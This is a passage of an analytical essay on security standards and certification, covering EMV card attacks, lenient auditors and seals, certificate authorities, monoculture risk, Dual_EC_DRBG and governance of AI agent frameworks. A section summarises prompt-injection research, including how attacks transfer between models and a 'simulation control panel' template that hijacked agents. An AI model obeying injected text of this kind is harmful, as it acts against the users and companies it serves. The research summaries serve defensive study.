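At the start of a payment, the card sends the terminal a list of the kernels it supports, and nothing protects that list. An attacker with a stolen Mastercard can replace its entry with Visa's, so the terminal runs the Visa kernel. Meanwhile, the attacker's second phone runs an ordinary Mastercard session with the card and obtains a valid code. The attacker copies the code into replies in Visa's format and adds the two changed bits from the earlier attack. In the successful tests, the payment request still reached the card's issuing bank, which found a valid code and approved the payment. Basin and colleagues paid more than $400 with a Maestro debit card, a Mastercard brand, without entering a PIN.

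Their 2020 analysis had missed this because it assumed that the terminal and the bank always agree on the kernel. Mastercard's protocol was still secure in the model, but its cards were not, because a thief could use them with another company's protocol. Some terminals declined the cards, presumably because their payment company sent the request to Visa's network, which detected that the card wasn't a Visa.

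Mastercard responded by checking on its own network that the card number and the chosen kernel belong to the same brand. The attack failed when the researchers repeated it with this check in place, but the list of kernels stayed unprotected. Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo (2023), in *Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs*, then found a flaw in Mastercard's own kernel. If the attacker changes the number that a terminal uses to look up a root key, the terminal can't check the digital signature, and many terminals continue anyway. The attacker can then switch the payment from PIN to a handwritten signature, for amounts up to 500 Swiss francs. The attack didn't work on Maestro cards until the researchers altered the list of kernels again to make a Maestro card pass for a Mastercard.

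Companies that accept agents under several protocols could be attacked through the weakest one. Suppose the support desk's database takes either ServiceNow's AI Passport or a token from Okta, and each incoming message states which kind of credential it carries. An attacker who can change that statement can choose the weaker check. The database therefore needs a protected record of which scheme each agent belongs to, and it should reject any message that doesn't match it. If the database also keeps an old scheme for a few remaining customers, every agent that can fall back to that scheme is exposed to its flaws.

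EMVCo has since written kernel 8, which it intends to replace all the others. Researchers have verified it in Tamarin and set out the conditions under which its guarantees hold. Similarly concentrated analysis helped TLS 1.3, but cards and terminals will benefit fully from kernel 8 only when they stop accepting the older kernels. Hofmeier and colleagues doubt that the industry can make a clean break with such a widely used standard. Even kernel 8 transmits the data that criminals have used to make copies of magnetic stripes.

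### Choosing a lenient standards body

Companies that write a standard can usually choose which organisation will endorse it, a practice economists call forum shopping. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) is the standard analysis. In the model, a sponsor, such as a company, wants users to adopt its new specification. Users can't judge the specification's quality, so the sponsor chooses a certifier to evaluate it. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's interests and how much to the users'. The certifier studies the specification and decides whether to endorse it, and the users then decide whether to adopt it.

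As a simplified example, suppose that a framework's net benefit to its users is equally likely to be anywhere between −1.5 and 0.5. The average is −0.5, so nobody adopts the framework without an endorsement.

| Body's rule | Chance of endorsement | Average benefit of endorsed frameworks | Do users adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse if the benefit is above 0 | 25% | 0.25 | Yes |
| Endorse if the benefit is above −0.5 | 50% | 0 | Just barely |
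| Endorse if the benefit is above −0.6 | 55% | −0.05 | No |

The sponsor picks the second body because it is the most lenient one that users will still believe. The sponsor's chance of an endorsement is twice what it would be with the strict body, but users' average gain falls from 0.25 to zero. A sponsor with a better framework can choose an even more lenient body. If the benefit lies between −1.25 and 0.75, users will trust a body that endorses anything above −0.75, and three frameworks in four will pass.

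Sponsors are constrained partly because users discount the endorsement of a body they know to be lenient. A sponsor with a mediocre standard therefore has to seek endorsement from a stricter body or offer users concessions, such as cheaper licences for its patents. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* concludes that regulators can't improve on the sponsor's choice when a standard is only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes matters worse when the standard is more attractive. These conclusions depend on users knowing how lenient each body is, and a small firm that has just bought its first agent is unlikely to know whether the Blueprint Alliance is stricter than CoSAI.

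*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) compared the model with the policies of real bodies. As the model predicts, bodies that favour technology owners ask them for fewer concessions, and the standards submitted to friendlier bodies tend to be better. Choosing a friendly body is therefore weak evidence against a standard, because a company with a strong design has less need of a strict reviewer. The study covered patents, licences and disclosure, and did not compare the security of standards from friendly and strict bodies.

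Okta took its blueprint to an alliance it had helped found instead of a formal standards body such as the IETF. Under the model, this could mean that the design was good enough to persuade buyers without a strict reviewer, or that buyers didn't know how strict the alliance would be. We can't tell which from the choice of forum. But anyone can read and criticise the blueprint, whereas a company's customers seldom see the evidence behind an audit.

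### Laboratories that the vendor pays

An auditor's client pays for the judgement and hopes it will be favourable. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces how this arrangement arose in computer security. A 1970 report for the US Department of Defense, by a task force under Willis Ware, recommended that experts inspect a system on behalf of the official responsible for it. The National Security Agency did the first evaluations itself. Under two later schemes, FIPS 140 for cryptographic equipment and Common Criteria for general security products, commercial laboratories do the evaluations, and the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.

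Both schemes have safeguards. A government body grants the certificate based on the laboratory's report, and it can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained to them about losing business.

They also found a case in which the government had no part in the process. The Ingenico i3300, a device on which shoppers enter their PIN, had a compartment at the back large enough to hide a bug. A criminal needed only to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs. Vendors advertised the device as having passed Common Criteria, but the researchers couldn't learn which laboratory had evaluated it. The British banks' association, which ran the scheme, had never involved the body that issues real Common Criteria certificates.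 It called such devices "evaluated" instead of "certified", and few shopkeepers would notice the difference.

A strict evaluation can also leave out the part that is vulnerable. The IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant computer in which banks kept their most valuable keys, earned the highest FIPS 140 level. The evaluators tested the hardware and its basic software, but not the banking software that IBM supplied to run on it. In 2001 attackers found a way to extract keys by giving that banking software an unexpected combination of weaker keys. Similarly, an auditor could certify the support agent's sandbox when the danger lies in a rule that lets the agent read the whole customer table.

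Murdoch and colleagues describe only a handful of cases, and because Murdoch helps fraud victims in disputes with banks, they were more likely to encounter certificates that had failed than ones that had worked. The cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they show how customers can suffer when a certificate is wrong. Banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence that a customer must have been careless or dishonest, while often keeping the certification report secret.

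### Seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of the privacy seals that commercial websites displayed in the 2000s. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on what they stated about themselves. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up at each site with a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

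In Edelman's data, 5.4% of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. A seal is useful to visitors only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. The TRUSTe seal appeared on 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites and 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones, so visitors should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. The pattern held when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

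The quality of TRUSTe's members also seems to have fallen over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, because he had no older test results. He attributes the decline to less reputable companies joining to benefit from the good name that reputable members had given the seal. TRUSTe did little to stop them. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change at a member site.

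TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, stating that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. This is a fair point about the certification process, but Edelman was measuring what sites did once they had the seal. A better objection is that the seal did not cover junk mail or spyware. TRUSTe mainly checked whether a site disclosed how it used personal data, and a site could disclose that it would send hundreds of emails a week. Visitors probably didn't read the seal so narrowly. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, although the tests were automatic.

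TRUSTe's stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, was run by the Better Business Bureau and required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. There would be about a 7% chance of a result that good if its members were no better than ordinary sites, so this is at best suggestive evidence that its seal identified more trustworthy sites. BBBOnLine's application process was slow, it had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe was more lenient, had more than twice as many members and stayed open, roughly as Lerner and Tirole's model would predict if many visitors don't know which issuer is lenient.

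### How browser makers disciplined certificate authorities

The market for web certificates began with the same weakness but developed a remedy. A certificate authority is a company that confirms to browsers that a web address belongs to whoever is running the site. Website owners choose and pay the authority, and for years the authorities competed mostly on price and convenience. Edelman mentions earlier work that also found reason to doubt the quality of their certificates.

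The incentives were even worse for certificate authorities than for privacy seals, because a browser accepts a certificate for any site from any authority on its list. A bank that picks the most careful authority gains little protection, since an attacker can get a certificate from the most careless one. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar, which had passed its audits, and issued themselves certificates for Google and hundreds of other names. Somebody used them to spy on the email of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

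Browser makers could act because they control the lists. They removed DigiNotar within weeks of the discovery, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can add certificates but nobody can quietly remove them. Since 2018, Chrome has required every new certificate to appear in such logs. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

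The logs exposed authorities' mistakes, and browser makers could punish the authorities by refusing to trust their certificates. In 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's own addresses without permission. Investigators then found many more problems, and by the end of 2018 Chrome no longer trusted Symantec's old certificates. Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established authority, in November 2024 after years of compliance failures. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also penalized an auditor in 2016. After finding that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates, it stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. The risk of losing all its work of this kind gives an auditor a reason to be strict that one client's fee can't easily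 outweigh.

Competition between certificate authorities brought benefits. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that began issuing free certificates in 2015, helped make encryption normal on small websites. But it competed on cost and ease of use, and the pressure to check identities properly came from browser makers, who don't pay for certificates and whose users suffer when an authority fails.

### Certificates for agents

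Buyers of agents can already ask for several kinds of assurance, which establish different things. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Assessors look at areas such as responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for improvement, but they don't attack the agents themselves. A certified company could therefore still run a support agent that gives customer records to an attacker. The certificate also covers only the part of the company that it submits for assessment.

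AIUC-1 applies more directly to agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the standard in 2025, and it combines an outside audit with technical tests repeated during the year. The company also arranges insurance for agents, which could supply part of the discipline that browser makers supply on the web, because an insurer that pays claims from its own funds loses money on a lax certificate. But a firm that earns a commission on each policy may gain from a lax certificate, at least until insurers stop working with it.

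Vanta, which sells software that helps companies prepare for audits, has published 65 open controls, so buyers and critics can see what a company promises and small firms don't have to pay to read the requirements. There is still a conflict of interest in deciding whether a company meets those requirements. ServiceNow has another conflict because it certifies partners' products and sells some of them.

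A dispute in the wider compliance market has given buyers a reason to look at the auditors' work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of supplying customers with invented evidence and sending them to auditors who approved it without proper checks. Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the reports. Even if Delve was right, its customers' own customers see a certificate and have no way to tell whether the auditor did any work.

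If the company with the support desk is choosing between certified agents, it would learn more from asking a few questions than from the name of the seal. It could ask who chose and paid the auditor, whether the certificate covers the version now on sale, whether the testers knew the defences and adapted their attacks, and whether it can see the full report. A supplier that refuses to share the report is much like the banks that relied on certificates in court but wouldn't show the reports.

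### When buyers can see the results

Supporters of competition between auditors can reply that most of these failures come from secrecy rather than rivalry. If buyers could see how often each auditor's certified agents go wrong, a lenient auditor would lose its reputation, its seal would be less useful to suppliers, and auditors would compete on credibility. The history of web certificates supports part of this argument, because once the logs made errors public, even a market leader couldn't rely on its reputation.

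Buyers would struggle to compare auditors by their results because incidents are too rare in a young market. If an auditor has certified 50 agents and none has caused a breach in its first year, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, since at that rate there is a 4.5% chance of seeing no breach. Edelman needed half a million websites to compare seals, and 287 sites were too few for a firm answer about the stricter one. Many breaches also never become public, and SAFE, the reporting scheme proposed by NVIDIA's alliance, would keep its reports confidential. This may encourage companies to report, but buyers couldn't use the reports to compare auditors.

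Attack tests produce results much faster. The public competition with 464 attackers produced enough attempts to rank the 13 models by the share of attacks that succeeded. An auditor that had to publish such figures for every agent it certified, failures included, would find it harder to sell an easy pass. But it could still choose weak attackers, and a supplier could choose the auditor with the weakest ones. The figures would be comparable only if a body that the suppliers don't pay set the same attacks for every auditor, or retested a random sample of certified agents each year and published how many its own attackers broke.

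Somebody also has to act on the figures. Publishing them changes little for the people whose records sit in the customer table, because they don't choose the agent or its auditor. Large customers, and insurers that pay claims from their own funds, could refuse certificates from auditors whose certified agents keep failing. Platforms such as Amazon's store already decide which agents to admit, so they could do this immediately, as browser makers do with website certificates. They would have to apply the rule to their own agents too, or rivals would have good reason to suspect that it was meant to keep them out.

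## Shared flaws and control over a shared standard

When an industry agrees on one standard, everyone who follows it shares its flaws. Security researchers call it a monoculture when many organisations depend on the same design or code, so that one attack can work against all of them. The word comes from farming, where a blight can destroy the whole harvest if every field holds the same crop.

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known case against monoculture in *CyberInsecurity*, a paper about Microsoft. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. Identical spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but an attack that works on the first machine will work on the spares too. Geer and colleagues therefore suggested that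 no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and to work with consortia on future ones, much as engineers write internet protocols. They objected to everyone running the same code and saw common interfaces as the way to let customers replace that code.

Critics replied that variety costs more and protects less than it seems to. According to CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, argued in a 2004 debate with Geer that if two operating systems each had half the market, attackers would learn to attack both. He also pointed out that Slammer had caused great disruption while infecting fewer than 0.2% of the machines on the internet. Dave Aucsmith, whose reply appeared beside an article by Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), observed that airlines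 standardise their aircraft to make maintenance cheaper, rather than buying many types in case a defect grounds one of them.

Bruce Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 paper, accepted some of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, updates and settings, which is one reason the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Staff who know one system well may protect it better than they would protect two. Schneier also thought two or three varieties were little better than one, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

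### The arithmetic of one standard or four

Suppose each standard has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw that attackers find before anyone repairs it. Organisations could all follow one standard, or they could be split equally among four standards that fail independently.

| Organisations affected | One shared standard | Four independent standards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 65.61% |
| A quarter | 0% | 29.16% |
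| Half | 0% | 4.86% |
| Three quarters | 0% | 0.36% |
| All | 10% | 0.01% |

On average, 10% of organisations are affected in both columns, so variety doesn't make a typical organisation any safer. It replaces a small chance that everyone is affected at once with a 34% chance that at least one group is. This is better if the harm grows faster than the number of victims. When a quarter of support desks fail, customers can go elsewhere, and the few specialists who can repair them may be able to keep up. If every support desk fails in the same week, there aren't enough specialists, and an insurer that covers them all may run out of money.

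Using different standards is worse than sharing one if an attacker needs only one weak supplier. The support desk's ticket system, database, identity system and agent platform might come from four suppliers that follow four standards, each with a route to the customer table. The company then has a 34% chance of losing the table, compared with 10% if all four suppliers followed the same standard. To bring the risk down to 10%, each of the four standards would need a failure rate of about 2.6%.

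Variety helps again if the attacker must defeat every design in turn. If a request for customer records has to pass two independent checkpoints, both fail only 1% of the time. Different designs can therefore help a company when placed one behind the other, even though they can hurt it when placed side by side.

### Shared specifications and shared code

Heartbleed, the most famous flaw in web encryption, was a mistake in OpenSSL, the dominant TLS program, not in the TLS protocol. An optional TLS feature called the heartbeat lets one computer check that another is still connected. It sends a short message along with the message's length, and the other computer sends the message back. The specification required programs to reject messages that overstated their length, but OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent about 64,000 characters, and receive whatever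 came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or the site's private key.

In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were vulnerable when the OpenSSL flaw became public in April 2014. So were at least 44 of the top 100. Several other TLS libraries handled heartbeat messages correctly or didn't support them, and Microsoft's web server was unaffected. Competition between programs had limited the damage without reducing interoperability, because vulnerable and safe sites used the same protocol and worked with the same browsers. Only two of the serious flaws OpenSSL had recorded over 13 years came from weaknesses in the protocol, and programming mistakes caused the rest.

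The one advantage of OpenSSL's dominance was that a single patch fixed most of the web. All but five of the top 100 sites were safe within 24 hours. Smaller sites were slower, and 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Many of the others had patched the flaw but not replaced their certificates. Of the sites still vulnerable 48 hours after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the private key that an attacker might already have copied.

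The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows that a monoculture can also develop without a standard. CrowdStrike competes with several other vendors to sell software that monitors computers for attacks. On 19 July it sent its customers new detection rules that made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 fields, and the program that read them, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it, and none of the tests exposed the problem. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a field that did not exist. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

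Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* says that computers running Linux or macOS were not affected. Airlines, hospitals and banks still had to stop work, because many of them used the same supplier. Geer and colleagues' proposed cap for operating systems would not have prevented this even if regulators had applied it to security software, since a product can have a small share of all computers and still run on the ones that matter most.

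CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release new rules in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to larger ones, and to let customers decide when to install them. Staging creates some temporary variety within a single product. Memory randomisation in operating systems creates permanent variety by putting a program's data at different addresses on each machine, so an attack written for one address fails elsewhere. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* describes this randomisation as a way to create diversity within one system.

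Shutting down agents automatically carries a similar risk. Suppose a vendor that monitors agents for thousands of companies releases a faulty rule that mistakes ordinary customer lookups for theft. The vendor sends a warning in the common format, each company's identity system acts on it, and thousands of support agents stop within minutes, even though every message was valid. Blueprint Alliance warns against drastic responses that could cause "a self-inflicted outage". It advises companies to automate responses only after monitoring has established what normal behaviour looks like, and to test the kill switch regularly on an agent that isn't doing real work. Companies should also ask their vendors to release detection rules in stages.

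### Whether separate designs fail separately

The 0.01% figure holds only if the four standards fail independently. Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it, and then went through a million more. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the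 time.

However, two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. In two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, often at both universities. Several students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. The specification was clear on these points, but students made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

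Variety still helped. An average program failed about 700 of the million tests, while the two programs in an average pair failed about 13 of the same tests. Adding a second program therefore cut the chance of a complete failure by a factor of about 54. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been about 1,900.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not hold for other programs. The programs they tested had at most about 1,000 lines, and the programmers were students, although the most experienced of them made several of the shared mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the experiment.

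Something similar happened in Bitcoin, where several groups wrote their own versions of the network's software. In *Risks of multiple implementations* (2018), Greg Maxwell, a longtime developer of the dominant version, recalls a bug that crashed one group's software and was effectively present in another's, though the code was different. He concludes that multiple versions add risk. His own project had the most to gain from that conclusion, and Bitcoin is unusual because its computers must all agree on every transaction.

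Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have returned to the method now that language models can write programs cheaply. Versions from one model may vary less than the students' programs, just as copies of one model don't count as independent reviewers.

The rival agent frameworks are less independent than the 27 programs. Docker helped write both Agent Baseline and the Blueprint, both assume that agents will use the same protocols, such as MCP, and companies that follow either one mostly choose from the same few language models. Suppose the four standards in the earlier example share a component with a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, and each standard's total risk is still 10%. All four would then fail together about 5% of the time, 500 times as often as when they were independent. The chance that at least one fails would drop from 34% to 23%.

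### Attacks that carry over between models

For prompt injection, the shared component is the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the study of the competition with 464 attackers, shows that attacks tend to carry over to weaker models. The researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two others, though four models that couldn't process images were tested on only 2,449 of them. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the others 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

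Contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated these figures. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern without a contest. Injections that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked other models in 82.5% of cases on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that hijacked the weaker DeepSeek-R1.

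Attackers don't need access to the model they want to hijack, either. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained language models to write injections, using only software-development tasks. These models also succeeded in shopping and everyday tasks, against models they had not trained on, and their skill carried over to AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found, however, that attacks a program had refined on small open models did not work on GPT-5. The competition's attacks also seldom carried over in that direction.

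An attacker would therefore do best to develop attacks on the most resistant model available and then use the successful ones against other models. Having four frameworks does little to prevent this, because two companies could follow different frameworks, use models from different makers, and still have their agents hijacked by the same sentence in a support ticket.

The frameworks could affect what happens after an agent is hijacked. In Docker's version of the support desk, a hijacked agent has authority over one customer's record, while in the Blueprint Alliance's scenario it can read far more. A mistake in one framework's rules for database access may not exist in the other's. Variety therefore helps most in the controls outside the model, where the designs differ. A company that uses a second model to check the first should choose the more resistant of the two as the checker, since an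 attack that fools the more resistant model will probably fool the other as well.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the curves that looked guilty

Shared flaws can come from honest mistakes, but the people who write a standard can also introduce them deliberately. The best evidence comes from Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), the random number generator that a proposed TLS extension would have made easier to exploit.

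Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers for its keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four approved generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. The standard listed their coordinates but not where Q came from. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then both at Microsoft, pointed out that whoever chose the points could know a secret number connecting them. Anyone with that number and about 32 bytes of the generator's output could work out its internal state and predict everything it produced afterwards. Nobody else could calculate the secret number, so outsiders couldn't prove that the NSA had it.

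An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own points, which would have removed the danger. But products that needed a FIPS 140 certificate, which the US government requires for much of the cryptography it buys, had to use the points printed in the standard.

The generator was also much slower than the other three, so most developers had little reason to choose it. RSA Security nevertheless made it the default in its toolkit for programmers. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described the agency's efforts to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. NIST removed the generator from its draft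 in 2014 and from the final standard in 2015, eight years after the warning.

Control of a backdoor can pass to someone else. The network equipment maker Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with a different Q from the standard's. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Researchers who examined the code found that intruders had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Anyone who knew the secret number behind the new Q could decrypt customers' private traffic.

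The standard offered three other generators, and most products used one of those, which limited the harm. The standard was also public, so Shumow and Ferguson needed only its text to identify the weakness. Even so, NIST did not move to withdraw the generator until after the leak.

The NSA was also the source of some unexplained numbers that now look innocent. In 2000, NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves that became some of the most widely used in the world for digital signatures and for agreeing on keys. Each curve's formula came from running a starting number, called a seed, through a scrambling function, so that nobody could choose the formula directly. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. Some cryptographers worried that the agency knew of a secret weakness in, say, one curve in a billion, and had tried seeds until it found such a curve.

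In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found, in under half an hour, that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Earlier searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds were based on a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Someone looking for a weak curve would have had to discard enormous numbers of seeds, and such a simple origin leaves little room for that. The finding makes a backdoor much less plausible, but it isn't evidence against the curves having a weakness that the NSA itself didn't know about.

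The two cases looked alike from the outside because in both a powerful agency had supplied numbers without explaining how it chose them. A note in 2000 on how the agency generated the seeds would have prevented 26 years of suspicion. Dual_EC_DRBG had no such note, so a careful reader should have refused to use it, and the leak later proved that reader right. IBM's silence about the design of DES also caused suspicion in the 1970s, though the reasons for the design turned out to be good.

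Although agent frameworks have no secret constants, they contain choices that favour somebody, such as which components are compulsory, which protocols are recommended, and which agents are exempt. Publishing the reasons for these choices, along with the rejected alternatives, would let outsiders judge the choices without guessing at motives.

### Who can change the rules

A company that builds its systems around a framework can inspect the current text, but it also depends on whoever writes the next version. Four kinds of rules determine how well it is protected. Voting rules determine whose objections count, and fees determine who can afford to take part. Patent rules matter because a member might own a patent on something the standard requires. Rules on leaving matter because a member's promises might end when it leaves.

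In the 1990s, the chip designer Rambus took part in meetings where JEDEC, the memory-chip industry's standards body, worked on a common design for computer memory. Rambus left in 1996 and then demanded royalties from manufacturers, saying that chips built to the standard infringed its patents. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled that Rambus had deceived the other members by hiding its patent plans, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 2008, partly because JEDEC's disclosure rules were vague.

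The protocols that agents use have fairly well-developed governance rules. The IETF charges no membership fee and requires participants to disclose relevant patents they know of. At the OpenID Foundation, which publishes CAEP, anyone can join a working group after signing an agreement that covers patents, and the foundation's members vote on final specifications. Anthropic transferred MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Paying members sit on that foundation's board, while the protocol's maintainers decide technical changes. CoSAI operates under OASIS Open, an established standards consortium. Its sponsors have seats on the governing board, but outsiders can contribute to its public projects.

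The Blueprint contains no such rules. It is offered "for open community use" but does not say how the twelve founders vote, what a new member pays, whether members will license their patents, or what happens to a member's contributions if it leaves. These omissions were less important when the Blueprint was only a document to read, but they would become important if customers started to require it in contracts, because a supplier could then lose business after a change it had no say in.

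NVIDIA's alliance draws on existing Linux Foundation projects, but its critics want clearer rules. In *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, Muncaster (2026) quotes Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, who wants the leading model developers to take part and the industry to agree on who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, thinks many of the new initiatives aim to set standards before governments regulate. If he is right, the companies that write the rules now may also influence what regulators later require.

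### Founders whose products fit the design

The Blueprint doesn't name a product for any of its main components, but the founders sell something for most of them.

| Component in the Blueprint | Founders that sell this kind of product | Some suppliers outside the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Directory of agents | Okta, ServiceNow | Microsoft, SailPoint |
| Gateway that inspects traffic | Zscaler, Proofpoint | Palo Alto Networks, Cisco |
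| Inventory of weaknesses | Wiz, CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft |
| Monitoring of running agents | CrowdStrike | Microsoft, SentinelOne |
| Isolation for running code | Docker, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud | NVIDIA, Microsoft |

Some of the wording also comes close to describing products sold by Docker, one of the founders. The Blueprint recommends building agents from minimal base images, which are stripped-down starting packages for software, with signed proof of their origin and frequent rebuilding to fix newly discovered flaws. Docker sells hardened images of that kind. The advice is sound, and other companies sell such images too, so the overlap does not prove bias and is to be expected when specialists write about their own fields.

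The directory deserves the most attention because hosted agents get no access without an entry in it. A company can replace a gateway without changing much else, but replacing the directory means moving every agent's identity, owner and permissions. Okta's position as the obvious supplier of the directory is therefore especially valuable.

The founders have a reasonable defence. Sandeep Kumbhat of Okta told SC Media that members would exchange signals through standard calls and existing protocols instead of building elaborate connections between their products. Todd McKinnon, Okta's chief executive, said that no single company can secure AI agents. Under the Blueprint, integrators are also supposed to connect the products a company has licensed, including gateways, rather than replace them. Somebody had to pay for the work, and the vendors know where their own products fail to connect. Formal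 procedures don't guarantee a better result. Dual_EC_DRBG went through public comment at NIST and was approved by an international standards body.

But Kumbhat also told SC Media that Microsoft's apps were "not in the race" for real agents, an odd remark from a neutral party about its main competitor. A more convincing test than the members' checks on their own platforms would be to replace Okta's directory with Microsoft's or SailPoint's, run the whole sequence from registration to shutdown, and publish what broke. If the sequence worked, customers would have evidence that they could leave Okta without leaving the architecture. The alliance could also publish rules for voting, patents and departures while membership is still small, before any member has much to lose by agreeing to them.
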